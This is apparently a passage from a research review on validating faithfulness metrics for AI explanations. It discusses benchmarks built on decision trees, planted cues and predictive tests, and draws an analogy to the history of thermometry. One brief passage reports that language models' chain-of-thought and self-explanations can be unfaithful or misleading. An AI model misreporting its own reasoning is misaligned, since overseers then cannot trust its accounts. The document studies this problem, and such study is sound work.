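Psychologists check validity by testing whether two measures of the same aspect correlate more than measures of different aspects. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* applies this test to explanation metrics, so two measures of faithfulness should correlate more with each other than with a measure of readability. The question here is whether groups of faithfulness metrics also behave like measures of separate aspects.

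The evidence is mixed. In the benchmark by Saifullah and colleagues, the metrics that agreed strongly come from all three groups, while infidelity did not agree even with faithfulness correlation, the other correspondence metric. The grouping would suggest nearly the opposite, though the standardised settings and infidelity's failure to distinguish the methods may partly explain the mismatch.

By contrast, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) found only weak correlations between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a model that answers questions about images and explains its answers. The correlation was 0.015 on the text and −0.149 on the image. These correlations were calculated across individual examples, while Saifullah and colleagues compare rankings of methods, which average out much of the noise. In language models, Sun and colleagues found that training on one metric slightly improves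 most others, which is consistent with a small shared component.

The size of the gap between groups should also depend on the model. If a model simply adds up the effects of its features and every metric uses the same replacement values, sufficiency and comprehensiveness carry the same information. For any rationale $R$, with $s(\varnothing)$ as the score when every feature is removed,

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = \big[s(x) - s(\varnothing)\big] - \text{comprehensiveness}(R)$$

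The bracket is the same for every rationale, so the rationale that scores best on one metric also scores best on the other. The features' exact contributions also get perfect scores on infidelity and faithfulness correlation. For such a model, faithfulness is in practice one quantity, and the conflict in the "or" model comes entirely from the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

An experiment could distinguish between two of these views. Researchers could build a series of models with increasingly strong interactions and compute every metric exactly, using the same replacement value throughout. The metrics should agree on all the models if they differ mostly because of measurement error, but the groups should disagree more as the interactions grow if they test different claims.

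Statistical analysis of existing scores is less helpful. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which studies metrics for machine-written text, describes how to look for a common factor behind a set of metrics and then check whether the remaining variation is still correlated, which would suggest further dimensions. The paper notes that these methods show only whether underlying quantities exist and how many there are. A strong common factor among removal metrics could be faithfulness, or it could be how quickly a model loses confidence when its input is unusual.

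## Validating metrics without ground truth

Even if faithfulness covers several quantities, a metric can be a good or bad measure of one of them, and researchers need a way to tell. The difficulty is a regress:

1. To validate a metric, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know.
2. To know how faithful an explanation is, they need either ground truth or a validated metric.
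3. For most trained neural networks, nobody has ground truth.

Every validation therefore depends on an earlier one, and there is no first.

### The Challenge of Unverifiability

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* calls the lack of ground truth for explanations the Challenge of Unverifiability. Researchers train a model on data, generate an explanation from the model, and score the explanation with a metric. They can check the data and the model by comparing the model's predictions with the data's labels, but they have no correct explanation to compare with the generated one. Any error in the explanation carries over into the score, so a bad score could come from either a bad explanation or a bad metric.

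Hedström and colleagues conclude that researchers can test a metric's reliability, as MetaQuantus does, but not its validity. Researchers can therefore rule out a metric but not confirm one. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, add that reliability tests rest on assumptions about how a good metric should behave, and that Tomsett's and Hedström's groups made different assumptions.

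Some researchers skip metrics and instead require explanation methods to satisfy axioms, but this doesn't work either. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a useless explanation, which gives every pixel the same importance, satisfies several popular axioms.

The Challenge of Unverifiability has an exception, which Hedström and colleagues state in a footnote: perfect knowledge of the model would provide true explanations.

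### A model with a known explanation

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used that exception by testing metrics on decision trees. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes/no tests on single features, so anyone can read the path it took for a given input. The researchers trained one tree on each of two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on black or textured backgrounds. Each tree had to output a number that depends on how many of each shape are present.

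Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran four metrics from the Quantus library (region perturbation, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and infidelity) on correct explanations of a decision tree's predictions for 2,000 test images. Each explanation consisted of the pixels tested along the tree's path, with each pixel's importance set by the impurity criterion, which measures how well a test separates the training examples. None of the metrics gave these explanations a perfect score. The best was 30% away from the expected value, and the researchers concluded that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

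That conclusion is too strong, because a perfect score may not have been possible. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if pixels A and B are both bright and 0 otherwise. For an image where both are bright, blackening A, B or both lowers the output by 1. For an infidelity of zero over these three changes, A and B would each need a contribution of 1, but their contributions would also need to sum to 1, which is impossible. The best compromise gives each pixel 2/3, for an infidelity of about 0.11. The score stays above zero even though nothing is wrong with the metric or the explanation, because adding up separate contributions can't represent an "and".

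The importance numbers are also doubtful. Impurity reflects how useful a test was across the training data, which can differ from how much the pixel affects the output for one image. The path shows which pixels the tree used, but not the correct amount of importance for each, which the benchmark also needs. The 30% therefore includes errors in both the metrics and the importance numbers.

### A known order of explanations

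A benchmark doesn't need a perfect score if it checks only whether a metric ranks explanations correctly. Selbæk and Hammer do this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) by damaging explanations by known amounts. Their explanations are curves that show how each feature's value raises or lowers the output. They added noise in proportion to each curve's size, or shuffled a curve's values so that each effect belonged to the wrong feature value.

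The table shows how often each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, averaged over 13 datasets. Guessing would give 0.5. The second row is Selbæk and Hammer's own metric.

| Metric | Noise, half the curve's size | Noise, twice the curve's size | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Induced predictor | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
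| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Max-sensitivity did very well, but it measures only how stable an explanation is, and noise or shuffling makes a smooth curve jagged. An explanation that gave every input the same wrong attribution would score perfectly. So a metric can pass this test without measuring faithfulness, at least when the noise or shuffling affects what it does measure.

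The infidelity result may also be weaker evidence about the metric than it seems, because Selbæk and Hammer used small perturbations, which test slopes, while their explanations consist of contributions. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 3x$ and the inputs are −1 and 1. The contributions are −3 and 3, but the slope is 3 at both points. If $x$ falls by 1, the squared errors are 36 and 0, which average 18. Swapping the two contributions changes the errors to 0 and 36, and the average is still 18. Infidelity can't distinguish the intact explanation from the shuffled one in this example, although noise would usually make the errors larger. This failure to distinguish them would produce a rate near 0.5, so it probably isn't the only reason for the 0.347.

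### Planted cues

For neural networks, researchers often build a known explanation into the data. They might add a small stamp to every photograph of a horse, train a network, and treat the stamp as the correct explanation for "horse". Hedström and colleagues object that such labels may not match what the model does. The network may also have learned the shape of a horse, and the benchmark would then penalise an explanation for correctly marking the horse.

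Researchers can check whether the network relies on the stamp by removing it from test photographs and seeing whether accuracy falls to chance. But this is a removal test, the kind of measurement the benchmark is supposed to validate. It is safer to design the data so that only the stamp predicts the label. Even then, the network might use only one corner of the stamp, and an explanation that marked just that corner would look incomplete.

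Changing or building the model directly gives researchers more control, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable ground truth. Some edits in the causal diagnosticity experiments failed, which left explanations with the wrong labels. Even with compiled transformers, where researchers know the whole program, the "true" circuit depended on the type of ablation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* argues more generally that labels from these tests depend on how the task and intervention are designed.

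Another problem with planting hints in prompts is that they reveal an unfaithful chain of thought only if the model follows them. If a model ignores every hint, the test can't show whether its explanations are faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that language models now follow hints less often, and that tests that look for reasoning errors are losing their signal for the same reason.

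Results from simple models may also not apply to complex ones. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build ground truth before they turned to reliability statistics. They generated images using rules from tests of human visual reasoning so they could work out the correct attributions, but this restricted them to very simple models. The results did not match those from more complex models and datasets, and they mention the attempt only in a footnote.

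A metric that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a metric that fails on a decision tree may do so because of something specific to trees. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note, for example, that their trees' explanations mark a few scattered pixels, while convolutional networks usually respond to local patterns.

### Predicting the model's output

Researchers can't observe the correct explanation, but they can observe what the model outputs. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer's metric tests this in three steps:

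1. **Get one curve per feature.** Partial dependence plots (PDP), which show the model's average prediction as one feature varies, are already curves. For SHAP and LIME, they group a feature's attributions into 20 bins by the feature's value and average each bin.
2. **Add up the curves.** For a new input $x$, the predictor is $g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$, where $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$ and $\alpha_0$ is a constant.
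3. **Compare with the model.** The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that $g$ reproduces on unseen data. Always predicting the average output scores about 0, and a worse predictor scores below 0.

Only the constant is fitted, so the predictor can't learn from the data what the explanation left out. Across the 13 datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798, PDP 0.702 and LIME 0.540. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the curves' values, SHAP's score fell to −0.416.

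A low score can mean that the explanation is poor, or that no sum of separate curves, one per feature, could describe the model well. To tell these apart, Selbæk and Hammer calculate $R^2_{\text{add}}$, the share of the model's variance that an additive function can reproduce. For example, if $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$ and each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, the output has a variance of 2. The best additive function is $x_1$, which leaves out the interaction and reproduces half of the variance, so $R^2_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. A score of 0.2 on this model is therefore poor, but 0.5 is as good as an additive explanation can get.

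When the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is provably the best additive description, so its score is the ceiling. This guarantee fails when features are correlated, and on the real datasets, 48% of the scores from methods other than PDP were above the supposed ceiling. Comparing a score with the ceiling therefore cleanly distinguishes a bad explanation from a model that isn't additive on synthetic data with independent features, but only approximately on most real data.

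Selbæk and Hammer suggest checking for this by fitting a weight to each curve and seeing whether the predictor improves. With independent features, the gain was within 0.4% of zero for three of the four model types. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, the gain reached 59% for a neural network but only 4% for a random forest, so the check can detect correlation but doesn't measure its strength.

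Fitted weights also raised LIME's score from 0.540 to 0.762. LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but were too flat. Whether that makes LIME unfaithful depends on whether its explanations are meant to give the size of each effect or only its pattern.

Predictive accuracy is also a limited test of an explanation. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer built curves without any explanation method, by averaging the model's own output in each bin of a feature's values. With fitted weights, this control scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP and 0.823 for SHAP. They reasonably take the control's lower score as evidence that the binning isn't responsible for the results. But the gap is small, and the control reflects only association. If a lender's model uses income and ignores postcode, the control's curve for postcode would still slope if the two are correlated. An explanation could make the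 same mistake and lose little predictive accuracy.

A badly designed predictive test can give a score that doesn't depend on the individual attributions. For example, one could turn SHAP into a predictor by adding up the attributions for each training example and averaging the totals of nearby examples. Each total equals the model's output minus its average output, so the predictor doesn't use how SHAP divides that total among the features. Made-up attributions with the same totals would get the same score.

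*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that language models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour. Such explanations can still mislead in particular cases. In a task predicting people's incomes, education level was associated with a 60% higher risk of a highly misleading explanation, while race, sex and age made almost no difference.

### Stable explanations that are wrong

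In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that robust explanations, which stay the same across repeated runs and changes to the input, should help uncover a model's real reasoning even when researchers haven't settled on a criterion for faithfulness. They also argue that different robust explanations should share some findings, which researchers could trust.

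The argument works if wrong explanations tend to be unstable. Errors from random sampling, such as KernelSHAP's when it uses too few samples, do make explanations unstable, but systematic errors don't. For example, the edge detector from the CIFAR-10 experiment is perfectly stable.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine "el". Suppose one neuron causes this choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession. Or it might detect men, which would not imply bias. Both explanations are perfectly reproducible on any text like the training data, even though one of them is wrong.

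Lee and colleagues call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. They want an explanation to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. This is a harder test than Selbæk and Hammer's, which uses a random quarter of the same dataset. If two features always occur together in that dataset, an explanation that credits the wrong one predicts just as well as one that credits the right one.

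The harder test takes more work because someone has to think of the rival explanation and then design an input that distinguishes the two. Unfamiliar inputs can also make a model behave strangely, a problem that also affects scores computed after removing pixels.

### Checking thermometers without a thermometer

Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, calls it the problem of nomic measurement. We can't see temperature directly, so we infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of liquid. The inference requires a law connecting the two, but testing that law requires already knowing the temperature. For faithfulness, the visible quantity is usually a change in the model's output.

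The choice of liquid mattered. These three thermometers agree at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers set them to, but not in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the 1770s, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water and comparing the readings with the calculated temperature of the mixture. At a calculated 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which John Dalton later disputed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' test with decision trees has the same weakness, because it depends on the theory that supplies the known answer being correct.

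In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest criterion, requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one of them read 354 and another 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This tested reliability, but as Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, it did not prove that the air thermometer was correct. Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough to continue.

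Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists use a standard they don't fully trust to build a better one, then use the new standard to correct the old. According to NYU's notes on the first chapter, thermometry began with the sensation of hot and cold, then moved to thermoscopes, which show that one thing is hotter than another without giving a number, and then to thermometers with fixed points. A thermoscope has to agree with sensation most of the time, but it can also correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that was in hot water and warm to one that was in cold water, but a thermoscope shows that the water has one temperature.

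The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes this circularity as harmless, because scientists refine the concept and its measurement together. The same could happen with faithfulness. Researchers have already found faults in metrics by using rough expectations, such as that a real attribution should score better than random numbers. They have also changed the concept, for example by separating what a model depends on from what is enough to support its prediction.

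### When the instruments do not converge

The process can fail. NYU's notes compare it with Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess and may never converge if the first guess is bad. Regnault's criterion can also be inconclusive, either because no type of thermometer passes or because several types pass but disagree with each other.

Both failures occur with faithfulness metrics. None of the metrics that Tomsett and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 ranked explanation methods consistently enough across images to meet the usual standard. In the three-feature "or" model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are each perfectly consistent but conflict with each other.

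The thermometers' disagreement was also milder than that among faithfulness metrics. Every column in the table rises from top to bottom, so all three thermometers rank the listed temperatures in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps. (Water thermometers do fail near freezing, where water contracts as it warms.) Faithfulness metrics often disagree about which of two explanations is better. In Chang's terms, the field is trying to choose between thermometers without yet having a dependable thermoscope.

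Regnault's criterion assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. If "faithful" can mean several things, the principle can't hold for faithfulness as a whole, and iteration won't make all the metrics converge. The principle could still hold for one specific claim, such as "the model's score would fall if these words were missing".

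Agreement among faithfulness metrics would not prove them correct. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to NYU's notes, Chang's view is that the standards used by Wedgwood's critics were as poorly established as his, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. Such agreement is some evidence of accuracy if the instruments work in different ways, but much weaker evidence if they share a mechanism, as pixel flipping, insertion and deletion do.

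If the metrics never converge, faithfulness may be a concept like poverty. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, such concepts are too varied for one scale, and researchers should use several measures suited to their purpose. Regnault's method would then apply to each claim separately. For the claim that a network used the information in certain pixels, researchers could compute a metric with many replacement values that all remove that information, and keep the metric only if the rankings agree. This would be hard for images, since Picard and colleagues found no fully suitable replacement among the 11 they compared.
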